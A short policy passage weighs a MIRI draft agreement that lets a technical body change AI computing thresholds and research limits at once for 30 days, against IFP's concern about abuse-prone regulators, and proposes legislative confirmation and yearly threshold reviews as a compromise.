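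The MIRI draft lets its technical body change computing thresholds and the limits on research immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless the agreement's council objects. This keeps the thresholds from becoming outdated, but it gives a few officials much power over an industry. IFP lists the risk of misuse among its criteria and wants to avoid any new regulator that is easy to abuse. One compromise is to let officials change a threshold at once, require a legislature to confirm the change within a fixed period, and review every threshold yearly even if nobody has used it. Each review would also give the evaluators and lawyers some practice, because they would have to say what they would do if a company crossed a threshold that week.
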